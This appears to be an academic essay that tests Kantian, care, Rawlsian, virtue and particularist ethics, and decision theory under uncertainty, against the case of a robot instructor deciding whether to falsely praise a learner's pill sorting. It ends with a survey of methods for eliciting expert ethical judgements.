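A robot with two labels could not do much tailoring, because it has no names or special circumstances from which to build a convenient exception. But it can't recognise legitimate exceptions either, and a famous case in Kantian ethics depends on one. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. In an essay of 1797, Kant refused to allow a lie even here. Korsgaard thinks Kant's universal law test permits it, because the murderer is hiding his intentions. He assumes you don't know who he is, so he would believe your answer even if everybody lied to murderers, and the lie would still work. If he had announced his plan,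 the argument would fail, and Korsgaard says you should then refuse to answer. Her verdict therefore depends on whether the murderer has revealed his plan, which a summary such as "murderer asks for victim's location" would leave out.

The same reasoning raises a problem for the pill lesson. A learner with severe memory loss might go on believing false praise however common it became, because they would never remember learning about the practice. A maxim of falsely praising learners who cannot remember being deceived might then pass the universal law test. In discussing the murderer, Singh assumes that everyone notices when a practice is universal. That assumption would help to block this result, but it is least plausible for these learners. The humanity test still rules out the lie, since the learner has no more chance to refuse it than anyone else.

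### The ethics of care

Nel Noddings's *Caring* (1984) describes a relation between a person who cares and a person who receives care. The carer has to attend fully to the other's situation, which Noddings calls engrossment, and then put their own energy into what the other needs, which she calls motivational displacement. The relation is complete only when the person who receives the care responds to it. Noddings doesn't offer a rule that one could apply to a written case, and she is suspicious of universal rules, partly because she thinks two people's situations are rarely similar enough for the same rule to suit both.

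Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care*, likewise rejects the assumption that moral reasoning improves as it becomes more abstract.

A care ethicist would want to know how long the instructor and the learner have known each other, what the learner hopes to get out of the lessons, how they reacted the last time someone corrected them, and who else looks after them. The survey gives only a professional role, an age group and a mood. "Older adult, frustrated" could describe a retired pharmacist who is humiliated at failing a task she used to do for a living, and who may want the instructor to be blunt with her. It could also describe a man who is frightened of losing his home if he can't manage his own medicine, and who may need to talk about that before he can think about pills.

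Borenstein and his co-authors object that strict ethical rules would ignore differences between individuals. Cruz and colleagues mention that familiarity between a person and a robot may be relevant to ethical decisions, but their surveys did not explore it. A robot could in principle get all of this information, some of it by asking and more over a year of lessons.

A care ethicist given only the survey's facts could still offer a provisional no. The learner depends on the instructor for safe medicine, and false praise ends the conversation before anyone finds out what is wrong. This may be why the ethics of care gave significant results in both of the survey's comparisons, although it seems to need a lot of detail. The ethicists may have thought dependence and danger were enough to decide the case, or they may have imagined a particular learner and judged that case.

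Now suppose that the learner has advanced dementia. They forget each correction within minutes, are distressed by the next one as if it were new, and will never fill their own organiser, because a daughter does it. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses several techniques involving some form of deception that human carers use with people with dementia, and asks whether robots should tell "white lies" to limit distress. For this learner, the lesson is a pleasant way to spend an afternoon rather than training, and a care ethicist might well approve of the praise. But the care ethicist would need to know more than the diagnosis, because someone in the early stages of dementia may care more than anyone about managing alone and hearing the truth while they can still act on it.

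Noddings's account requires engrossment, and it is doubtful that a robot is capable of that, however much it knows about the learner. If it isn't, a care ethicist may have advice for the people who put a robot in the room but none about how the robot itself should care.

### Rawls's theory of justice

Rawls intended his principles for a society's main institutions. He warned in *A Theory of Justice* that they might not work for private associations and might be irrelevant to the informal customs of everyday life. An ethicist could read the learner's entire medical file and still find nothing the principles apply to. If many of the ethicists thought so, that would explain the survey's high rate of "uncertain" answers under this theory, but the survey didn't record their reasons.

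In Rawls's thought experiment, people he calls the parties choose their principles behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil deliberately hides their class, their talents and their idea of a good life, so that they can't choose principles that favour themselves. They still know general facts about psychology, economics and politics. The survey's ethicists knew who they were but lacked facts about the case in front of them, so the veil doesn't in itself make the theory well suited to a judge with little information.

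Rawls also restores the missing information before anyone applies the principles. The veil lifts in stages, as people move from choosing principles to writing a constitution and then to making laws. When judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases, they have complete access to the facts. Rawls uses ignorance to prevent bias in the choice of principles, and he saw no merit in it for those who have to apply them.

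An ethicist who still wanted a Rawlsian answer could turn to less famous parts of the book. Rawls thought the parties would also accept some duties for individuals, such as helping people in need and showing them respect. He also discusses paternalism. The parties know their reason may fail one day, so they would agree to let others act for them when it does. Those who act must follow the person's settled preferences as far as they know them, and otherwise should secure the things any rational person would want. The less they know about the person, the more they should act as they would want others to act for them if they were behind the veil.

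That instruction explicitly covers missing facts, and it applies quite well to the pill lesson. Frustration is not a failure of reason, so it doesn't entitle the instructor to manage the learner's beliefs. Anyone behind the veil would presumably want to know that their medicine was in the wrong place. Rawls counted self-respect among the most important things people want, and an ethicist might use this to defend gentle treatment. But it would be odd to protect someone's self-respect by assuming that they can't bear to hear about a mistake. The answer is probably no, though it rests on a peripheral part of the theory.

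One added fact would bring the lesson closer to the main subject of Rawls's theory. Suppose the health service gives wealthy patients truthful human instructors and everyone else robots that flatter them. The question is now how a major institution distributes safety and respect. Rawls would ask whether the arrangement leaves the worst-off patients better off than any alternative would, and on the face of it, it doesn't. Unlike the nurse or the learner's request, this fact changes the question the ethicist has to answer without adding any detail about the conversation.

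### Virtue ethics

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. "Characteristically" excludes things a good person might do when drunk or exhausted. "In the circumstances" allows any fact about the situation that a virtuous person would notice, so the definition sets no limit on what a judge might need to know.

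Critics complain that this gives no guidance to anyone who isn't already virtuous. Hursthouse replies that every virtue comes with an instruction, such as "do what is honest" or "do what is kind", and every vice with a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". These rules, which she calls v-rules, are useful when facts are scarce. A robot that detects pills in the wrong places can classify "it's all correct" as dishonest without knowing the learner's history. Fisher and colleagues suggest that virtue-based or rule-based approaches might do better than optimising ones when information and computing power are limited.

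"Be kind" seems to recommend the lie. Hursthouse thinks many such conflicts between kindness and honesty are only apparent, because hiding an important truth from someone is sometimes no kindness, however much the truth hurts. Her reply works only if the truth is important enough. The description helps us judge this, since a mistake with medicine is normally important. So a virtue ethicist would reject the lie and expect the instructor to mention the mistakes, perhaps after a break.

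The v-rules are less informative about what the instructor should say instead. "I think Wednesday's might be in Thursday" and "half of these are wrong" are both honest, but a tactful teacher would know which one this learner needed to hear. The survey's yes-or-no question didn't require anyone to choose between them, but a robot in the lesson would have to decide what to say.

The verdict is less certain if the pills are coloured beads and the learner will never sort real medicine. The truth about the beads is not very important, so an honest person might let a mistake pass out of kindness, as they might with a friend who is proud of a bad painting. Some virtue ethicists would still object to saying that the sorting was correct, because making a false statement is different from letting a mistake pass. Beads would also change an act utilitarian's calculation, because nobody can overdose on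 them, but they would make no difference to a Kantian.

### Can an omitted fact change what the stated facts count for?

Jonathan Dancy argued for holism about reasons in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes his view that something can be a reason in one case and "no reason at all in another", and can even count on the opposite side. If he is right, the nurse, the learner's request and the beads may change how the other considerations count, as well as adding to them.

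An omitted fact can reverse a consideration. The learner's frustration seems to be a reason to offer comfort, but if the learner is frustrated because everybody keeps telling them how well they are doing, it is a reason to stop. The word "frustrated" appears in the description either way. Such a reaction is plausible, since 21% of the people who rejected all deception of a 70-year-old in the board game with a human opponent told Cruz and colleagues that it was insulting and patronising. An omitted fact can also strengthen or weaken a consideration without reversing it. For example, a wrong pill matters more if the learner has a heart condition.

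Dancy used holism to argue for particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that for particularists, an action's moral status depends on the configuration of features in its context. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, adds that particularists deny that anyone could state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason for or against an action. If they are right, a robot with twenty labels would do better than one with two, but no number of labels would guarantee that two matching lessons were morally alike.

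A robot that reasons from cases relies on a general moral principle even if nobody has given it one explicitly, because its designers have given it a measure of similarity. When it applies an old verdict to a new lesson because the performance and the mood match, it assumes that lessons which match in those two respects deserve the same verdict. A particularist would reject that principle, so the robot is not the particularist reasoner it might appear to be.

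Several positions are less drastic. W. D. Ross, whose theory the project dropped from its list, held one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he was a generalist about prima facie duties, the considerations that count for or against an act, and a particularist about what a person ought to do overall. For Ross, lying always counts against an act, even when kindness outweighs it. Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss an intermediate view called weak particularism, on which some considerations count for an act in some cases and against it in others, and others always count the same way. A weak particularist could say that frustration varies in this way but deception always counts against an act.

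Dancy himself allowed for default reasons, which are features that count for or against an act unless something in the situation switches them off. Other features count only if something switches them on. Critics reply that "lying counts against an act unless something switches this off" sounds very like a principle with exceptions, and that Dancy has therefore conceded more than he admits. On either view, an ethicist with a sparse scenario can presume that false praise is wrong until they find a reason to give up that presumption.

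Programmers have tried to build such presumptions into machines. Bonnemains and colleagues describe work by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who used a logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. This logic handles a conflict between "do not lie" and "do not let someone come to harm" by allowing exceptions to the rules. But somebody has to model every exception in advance, which particularists think is impossible.

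Default reasons also depend on what a judge may infer when a detail isn't mentioned. If a colleague tells you about the lesson and doesn't say that the learner asked for flattery, you can reasonably assume the learner didn't, because your colleague would have mentioned it. The survey's ethicists couldn't assume this, since the researchers had deliberately left details out. The robot can't either, because the learner may have asked for flattery without anyone recording it. A default reason justifies the robot in presuming that a lie counts against the act, but not in presuming that the lesson is an ordinary one.

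Fisher and colleagues describe a formal model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that gives a more exact idea of how much a machine would need to represent. The model divides a moral theory into two parts. The first specifies which properties of the options are relevant in each context, and the second ranks sets of those properties from better to worse. Dietrich and List call a theory universalistic if the same properties are relevant in every context, and relativistic if not. A machine that followed a relativistic theory would have to identify the context before it could determine which facts to look for. Even a universalistic theory ranks whole sets, so two properties can count differently together than their separate effects would suggest. The model can therefore accommodate a good deal of holism, but only if someone has specified the relevant properties and ranked all the sets. The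 number of possible sets doubles with each yes-or-no property, so twenty properties give more than a million.

### What each theory lacks in the pill lesson

Given the survey's facts, a follower of any of the five theories would probably reject the lie, though the ethics of care gives only a tentative answer and Rawls's theory has to be stretched to fit the case. But a nurse who checks the pills may reverse the act utilitarian's answer without affecting the Kantian's, while a request for encouragement casts the most doubt on the Kantian's. If the robot's designers recorded only five identical answers, they would lose these differences. They could instead store each answer with the fact that would change it, so that the robot had some idea of when to stop relying on the case.

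| Framework | Facts needed | Facts given | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Options, outcomes and their probabilities, everyone affected, gains and losses in welfare | Current mistakes and mood | Missing facts, above all the danger of the pills and whether anyone checks them |
| Rule utilitarianism | General effects of accepting false praise as a practice | The kind of situation | Missing facts about the practice, which research could supply; also which rule to test |
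| Kantian ethics | Circumstances, act and goal; whether the learner has consented | Circumstances, act and goal | Mostly interpretive, over the right description; consent is a missing fact |
| Ethics of care | The relationship, its history, this person's needs and responses | Professional role, age group and mood | Missing facts; scope as well, if a robot cannot care |
| Rawls's justice theory | How institutions distribute rights, opportunities and resources | One conversation | Scope, which more detail about the lesson would not fix |
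| Virtue ethics | Whatever a virtuous person would notice, especially how important the truth is | Enough to recognise the dishonesty | Small for refusing the lie; missing facts about what to say instead |

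## How should one act when the missing facts cannot be obtained?

A robot might know that a nurse's check would change its answer but have no way to find out whether anyone checks the pills. Meanwhile, the learner is waiting and may take the robot's silence to mean that the sorting is fine.

### The best act and the right act

In the fact-relative sense of "ought", an instructor ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those nobody in the room knows. In the evidence-relative sense, they ought to do whatever is right given the evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent believes, whether or not the evidence supports it.

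*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) gives the standard example. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. In the fact-relative sense, she ought to prescribe the cure. But she has no way to follow that advice, and we would blame her for prescribing B or C even if she guessed right. On her evidence, she ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

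The rule that an uncertain agent should do whatever is most likely to be best ignores how much worse one mistake can be than another. Under that rule, Jill would risk the patient's life by choosing drug B, which has an even chance of being the best choice, over drug A, which has no chance.

Expected utility theory takes this into account. Each possible outcome O gets a number U(O), its utility, and the expected utility of an act is

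EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(O, given the act) × U(O)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns the outcomes of Jill's choice a utility of 100 for a complete cure, 90 for a partial one and −100 for death. Drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and drug A has 90.

The two senses of "ought" may also help explain the ethicists' answers in the 2020 survey, which asked whether it would be okay to give false information. An ethicist who took the question in the fact-relative sense, and didn't know how dangerous the pills were, had a good reason to answer "uncertain". Another ethicist with the same information could have taken it in the evidence-relative sense and answered "no". The robot needs an evidence-relative answer, because it has to act on the evidence it has.

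### A nurse who probably checks

Suppose that false praise is worth +3 if a nurse will check the pills, because the learner has a better afternoon and keeps practising. If nobody will check, it is worth −40, because the learner may take the wrong medicine. Telling the truth is worth 0 either way. (These numbers are invented, and only the differences between them matter.) The instructor thinks there is a 0.9 chance of a check. The expected value of false praise is then

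0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−40) = 2.7 − 4 = −1.3

This is less than 0, so the instructor should tell the truth. Telling the truth is right on the evidence in every lesson, even though false praise would have been better, in the fact-relative sense, in nine lessons out of ten.

If p is the probability of a check, the expected value of false praise is 3p − 40(1 − p), or 43p − 40, which is positive when p is above 40/43, about 0.93. A robot programmed to assume a probability of 0.99 would calculate +2.57 and give the praise. If the clinic's records supported only 0.9, giving the praise would be right relative to the robot's beliefs but wrong relative to the evidence, and its designers would be to blame for the difference between the two.

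The verdict also depends on how bad the harm is. At a 0.9 chance of a check, false praise breaks even when the harm is −27 and has an expected value of +0.7 when the harm is −20. A real team would have to defend its choice between −20 and −40, and it isn't obvious what evidence would settle it.

The numbers can reflect more than welfare. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's presentation, utility represents how strong the reasons are for choosing an outcome, and those reasons can include facts about the act itself. Someone who thought lying was bad apart from its effects could subtract 5 points for it, which would give false praise a value of −2 even if a check were certain.

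### Asking, or handing the decision over

Now suppose that the instructor can ask a colleague whether a nurse will check. If the answer is yes, they can give the praise and gain 3. If it is no, they can tell the truth and lose nothing. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Without asking, the best expected value they can get is 0. The difference, 2.7, is what decision theorists call the value of information, and the instructor should ask if the interruption does less harm than that.

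Information can be worth more to someone who already knows more. The answer is worth most, about 2.8, when the probability of a yes is 0.93, where the instructor has no preference between the two acts. At 0.5 it is worth only 1.5, because it will often be no, and the instructor would then tell the truth, as they would have done without it. At 0.99 it is worth 0.4, because false praise is already very likely to be the better act.

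A good safe option also makes information less valuable. With Jill's utilities, learning which drug was the cure would be worth only 10 points because drug A is nearly as good as the cure, even though one of the other drugs is fatal. If the instructor could honestly praise the learner's effort and gain 2 whether or not anyone checks, asking about the nurse would be worth 0.9 instead of 2.7.

The colleague may be wrong. Suppose they always report a check when there is one, but also report a check in a fraction e of the cases where there is none. The value of asking then falls to 2.7 − 4e. If they are wrong in a quarter of those cases, it is 1.7. If they are wrong in more than about two thirds of them, the answer is worthless, and the instructor should tell the truth whatever the colleague says.

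The instructor could instead defer, which means letting someone else decide what to tell the learner.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Give false praise now | −1.3 |
| Tell the truth now | 0 |
| Ask a reliable colleague, then act | 2.7, less the cost of asking |
| Defer to someone who knows whether a nurse checks | 2.7, less the cost of waiting |
| Defer to someone who praises every learner | −1.3, less the cost of waiting |

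Deferring does better than asking when the other person knows something the robot wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as the learner's wish for blunt feedback. But a busy carer may know no more than the robot and may habitually praise everybody. Deferring to that carer would leave the learner worse off than if the robot had decided alone to tell the truth. "If in doubt, ask a human" is therefore safe only if the robot has some idea of what that human knows. The robot also needs something to say while it waits, and on these numbers it should not give false praise.

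### Prohibitions and small risks

A Kantian wouldn't accept that a nurse's check makes the lie worth telling, but may still be unsure whether a remark such as "well done" would deceive a particular learner.

A rule such as "do not deceive" is an agent-centred constraint if it forbids an act even when doing it would prevent several others of the same kind. The constraint is absolute if no consequences could justify breaking it. An absolutist can't plausibly forbid every act that might break a constraint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Almost anything the instructor says could leave a confused learner with a false belief. But a constraint that applied only when a violation was certain would almost never apply.

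The obvious compromise is to forbid an act only if it is more than, say, 0.1% likely to break the constraint, but it is hard to give a principled reason for choosing 0.1% instead of 0.2%. Such a threshold has a more serious problem when someone takes several risks. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates this with two skiers on different slopes, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting them. Your moral theory tells you to shoot people who are trying to kill, and absolutely forbids you to shoot people who endanger others by accident. You don't know whether either skier is trying to kill.

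If the threshold is 10% and each of two skiers has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one, considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both.

An absolutist could reply that the theory applies to each shot separately, not to the pair. But suppose you have only one bullet and are skilled enough to hit both skiers with it. That single act carries a 15% risk, so the theory forbids it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters morally.

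The makers of a robot are in much the same position as the marksman with one bullet, because they install a single policy for every lesson. Suppose they accept a risk of deception of up to 5%, and an encouraging phrase has a 4% chance of deceiving a learner each time the robot uses it. The phrase is then acceptable in any one lesson. But if the robot uses it once in each of twenty lessons, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one deception is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Installing the phrase therefore carries a risk far above the threshold, although each use falls below it.

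Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), propose applying the threshold separately to each person whose rights are at stake. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than an 8% risk of wrongful death, and the robot may use its phrase once with each of twenty different learners. Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), objects that the difficulty returns if the robot uses the phrase twenty times with the same learner. He also objects that the proposal favours exposing a great many people to a risk just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if someone in the larger group is almost certain to suffer serious harm.

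Another reply is to abandon thresholds and express the constraint in utilities. If avoiding violations has absolute priority, the agent must minimise the probability of a violation whatever else is lost, which is the demand for certainty again. A more moderate version puts a ceiling on the value of good consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Nobody may then knowingly kill an innocent person to save any number of others, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake. The number of bullets no longer matters, because only the outcomes and their probabilities count. The ceiling also causes problems, such as extreme caution about risks when the total is already close to it.

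Some deontologists reject utilities altogether. Suppose the instructor gives false praise without knowing whether anyone checks the pills, and a nurse happens to check them. Expected utility theory gives this outcome the same +3 as praise given when the check was certain. A deontologist may think that the instructor wronged the learner by risking their safety, even though no harm resulted.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

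The calculation about the nurse covers a few days at most, but a consequentialist who thinks all consequences matter has no obvious reason to stop there. Correcting the learner might make the lesson ten minutes longer. The instructor might then catch a later bus and slightly delay other people, and because of the delay one couple might conceive a different child. Everything that child does would be a consequence of the correction. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what we do. If rightness depends on those consequences, we also seem to be clueless about what is right.

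Greaves accepts much of this in *Cluelessness*. She rejects the idea that an act's effects die away, because changes in who is born spread with each generation. She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects cancel out. If each of n effects adds or subtracts the same amount at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. A million such effects would typically leave a total several hundred times as large as any one of them. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better consequences than another over all of time.

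But that conclusion is about fact-relative betterness. Greaves argues that, relative to the evidence, these remote effects make no difference. For every story in which a correction leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which false praise does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the −1.3 for false praise is unchanged.

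Greaves's argument needs some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman doubts this principle. If you know only that someone will take a book of a single colour from a shelf, the principle seems to give red a probability of one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but a much smaller one if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version. People rightly use the principle for a coin they know nothing about, and Bayesian statisticians rely on something similar when they start analysing a medical trial with a "flat" distribution. She concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies.

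Greaves is more worried by cases she calls complex, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't mirror each other the way the two dictator stories do. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), denies that the distinction between simple and complex cases holds, and thinks cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves allows.

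False praise in a single lesson looks like a simple case once the instructor has taken the nurse and the learner into account, but a policy of having every robot in a health service give false praise may be a complex one. The policy could keep thousands of people practising until they can manage at home, or patients could learn not to believe what machines tell them about their medicine. Trials could measure some of these effects over a year or two, but probably not over a generation.

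An agent can also be unaware of a possibility, which is worse than being unsure how likely it is. Jill knows that one of her drugs is fatal, but not which one. A robot that records only performance and mood can't represent a nurse, so it can't assign any probability to the nurse checking, not even one half. Someone has to think of that possibility before the robot can include it in a calculation.

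### Judging the decision from each way it could turn out

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a method, hypothetical retrospection, that begins with a search for such possibilities. He observes that after a serious accident, companies seldom say that it was an acceptable part of a plan to maximise total utility. They admit that they should have done more, or they blame somebody else. He takes this as a sign that expected utility is an unstable guide, because people abandon it once the harm has happened. In hypothetical retrospection, one instead imagines looking back on the decision after each of the various ways it could turn out, and chooses an option one could defend in every case.

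For the pill lesson, the procedure would go like this:

1. List the options, such as giving false praise and telling the truth.
2. For each option, look for the future developments, or branches, in which it would be hardest to defend. For false praise, nobody checks and the learner takes the wrong pills. For the truth, the learner gives up for good, and it turns out that a nurse would have corrected every mistake.
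3. Follow each branch far enough to include whatever is morally relevant, and describe the branches in the same terms. If one of them ends with the learner's health a week later, the others should too.
4. From the end of each branch, judge the original decision by the values and information that the instructor had when making it.
5. Choose an option that is acceptable from every branch. If there isn't one, choose the option whose worst branch is the least unacceptable.

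Step 4 distinguishes the method from avoiding regret. Someone who turned down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms and still think they decided correctly given what they knew. A person looking back may also appeal to branches that didn't happen. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building that never catches fire. The owner can defend the expense by pointing to the fires that might have happened.

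An instructor whose learner gave up after hearing the truth could say, "I didn't know whether anyone would check, and there was a one in ten chance that nobody would." That seems a good defence. An instructor who lied and whose learner was poisoned could say only that a check had been likely. Telling the truth is therefore acceptable whether or not there turns out to be a check, but lying is not. If the instructor could have asked someone, however, even telling the truth is a little harder to defend, because the learner's family could reasonably wonder why nobody phoned to find out.

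Imagining a particular injured person also makes it harder to ignore who bore the risk and who benefited. An expected utility calculation can offset a danger to the learner with a benefit to the clinic, such as a better completion rate. Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, although other considerations can override it. He would allow the exposure if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers endanger each other, for example, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Learners who are exposed to a risk of poisoning so that a clinic can report better figures are not compensated in this way.

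Hansson argues that imagining a decision in hindsight makes people take the possibilities more seriously, and can therefore change what they decide, even though they must still judge it by present values and information. This is a claim about human psychology, and it gives no reason to expect the same benefit in a machine.

### Turning outcomes into arguments

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program based on Hansson's method. The user lists the available actions and the branches that could follow each. A branch is a sequence of events, each with a probability, that make statements such as "the student passes" true or false. The user also enters utilities for some of these statements and lists forbidden ones to represent duties.

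The program turns every branch into an argument of the form "it was acceptable to do this action, which led to these consequences with this probability." It treats each argument as sound at first, then checks for attacks from branches of the other actions. An attack succeeds only if the attacked branch broke a moral principle that the attacking branch did not, and its action was more likely to break that principle than the alternative was. In the utilitarian version, any branch with a higher utility can attack, but the attack fails if the attacked branch's action had the higher expected utility. Each action starts with a score of 1, and the program subtracts the probability of each of its branches that an attack defeats. The program then selects the action with the highest score.

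The team tested the program on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system detects that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would help the student but would use the other students' data without their consent. The student has a 0.6 chance of using the book if the system recommends it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, and there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. These figures give the following expected utilities for three of the tests.

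| Utilities | Recommend | Ignore | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Pass +1, others find out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Pass +1, others find out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In another test, the team added a rule against misusing data. Every branch of "recommend" breaks the rule, so that action scores 0. "Ignore" loses the 0.7 probability that the student fails, because a utilitarian can object to that branch, and the program selects it with a score of 0.3. (One passage in the paper gives the probability of failure as 0.3, but the model implies 0.7.)

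In the pill lesson with a 0.9 chance of a check, the utilitarian version would choose to tell the truth. False praise scores 0.9 because an argument for honesty defeats the branch in which the learner is poisoned. The branch in which false praise goes well attacks honesty, but honesty keeps its score of 1 because it has the higher expected utility and can defend itself.

This option also has the highest expected value. With one utilitarian theory and one scale of utilities, every branch of the action with the highest expected utility can be defended. Every other action has at least one branch that does worse than some branch of the best action and cannot be defended. Ties aside, the program must therefore choose the action that maximises expected utility, so for a purely utilitarian robot, the arguments explain the choice but don't change it.

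The explanation may still be useful. If a daughter asked why the robot had upset her father when a nurse checks his pills anyway, she could be told that the robot hadn't known about the nurse and that there had been a one in ten chance of serious harm. She could dispute that more easily than a figure of −1.3. The program can also treat a duty as a duty, without anyone having to decide how many points to deduct for a lie.

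It is less settled how the duties and utilities combine. Suppose a check is 97% likely, which gives false praise an expected value of +1.71, and there is also a rule against deceiving the learner. If every attack counts, as in the team's account of the library, the utilitarian attack defeats honesty and the rule defeats false praise, so both score 0. The algorithm printed in the paper instead ignores a pair of attacks when the theories disagree about which branch loses, so it would choose honesty, by 1 to 0.97.

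The program also departs from Hansson's original account when no option is fully acceptable. Hansson would choose the option whose worst branch is least unacceptable, while the program chooses the option whose acceptable branches have the highest total probability. If one option has a 10% chance of an indefensible death and another has a 20% chance of an indefensible embarrassment, the program would choose the first.

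### What the method needs to be told

The method needs probabilities, as expected utility theory does. Kolker and colleagues let users enter words instead of numbers, using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. On Kent's scale, "almost certain" means 93%, give or take six percentage points. If a colleague says that a nurse's check is almost certain, the probability could be anywhere from 87% to 99%, and the expected value of false praise could range from −2.59 to +2.57, with the break-even point almost exactly in the middle.

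Philosophers disagree about how to act on a range of probabilities like this. On a permissive view, an act is allowed if it has the highest expected value at some probability in the range, so the instructor could either lie or tell the truth. Greaves leans towards the view that there may be no determinate fact about which act is permissible in such cases. A cautious rule is to choose the act with the highest worst-case expected value. That value is −2.59 for the lie and 0 for the truth, so under this rule the instructor should tell the truth. The cautious rule seems the most sensible for medicine, but choosing it is a moral decision that somebody has to make before the robot works with learners.

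The program also needs utilities. Kolker and colleagues accept Hansson's point that some goods, such as apples and a holiday in Hawaii, are hard to put on one scale. They let users sort utilities into classes, so that anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. Users then don't have to choose between −20 and −40 for a poisoning. But if poisoning is in a higher class than frustration, a one in a million chance that the nurse misses a mistake is enough to rule out the praise, however miserable the learner is. The team acknowledges that higher classes take priority however small the probabilities, and that the program cannot represent uncertainty about the utilities themselves.

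The part of Hansson's method most directly relevant to missing facts is the search for the branches that are hardest to defend. The 2023 program leaves out this search, so its user has to supply the branches. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) partly fill this gap in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* with an algorithm that plans sequences of actions and judges them by hypothetical retrospection. They tested it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The planner works out the possible branches from a model of the states, the actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It could find the branch in which nobody checks the pills only if someone had already included the nurse in the model.

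## How should expert judgements be collected?

Designers can't include a nurse in a robot's model until someone tells them that a nurse might matter. In 2020 some ethicists did point out missing facts, but only because they chose to write comments. The researchers could have used a different method of elicitation (getting judgements from people in a usable form) and asked every ethicist which facts they wanted and how those facts would change their answers. That would have taken more time from the ethicists, who were philosophy professors taking part in return for a gift card.

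### What each method records and loses

| Method | What researchers learn | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | A verdict that is easy to store and compare | How close the decision was, and why the expert made it |
| Ratings | Degrees of approval | What a middling score means |
| Vignettes (scenarios whose details researchers vary systematically) | How much each detail changes the verdict | The effect of any detail they didn't think to vary |
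| Free-text reasons | Assumptions and objections nobody expected | Time, and some accuracy when they sort the reasons into categories |
| Rubrics (scoring criteria written by experts) | A way to mark any reply, including unexpected ones | How the criteria should combine in a hard case |
| Delphi rounds, in which experts see one another's reasons | Which disagreements survive an exchange of reasons | Independent answers after the first round |

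Ratings work best when people rate several things separately. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, people rate how permissible a person's action is and how much prudence, justice, courage and temperance the person shows. Someone could then rate false praise as permissible but cowardly. Ratings are harder to interpret when the question names a framework. An ethicist who rates false praise three out of seven under Kantian ethics may think that it is a minor wrong, that Kantians disagree about it, or that their own judgement might be mistaken. Asking for a verdict and then for the ethicist's confidence in it would remove some of this ambiguity.

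The 2020 pill questions were already a small vignette study, because the researchers varied the learner's mistakes and mood. They also asked lay respondents to explain their answers in free text, but only once per scenario, after all the questions about it. According to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, they sorted these explanations by the learner's emotional state, when and why deception was acceptable, and, for the pills, how to encourage the learner. Because one explanation covers eight pill answers, it is often hard to tell which answer a reason supports.

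An ethicist writing a rubric for the pill lesson might award points for mentioning the mistakes, for acknowledging the learner's effort, and for finding out what the pills are. Researchers use similar rubrics to grade language models. If the points are simply added up, a warm and tactful reply could earn most of them while telling the learner that a badly filled organiser is correct, so some criteria have to be compulsory.

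### Reasons that other people can see

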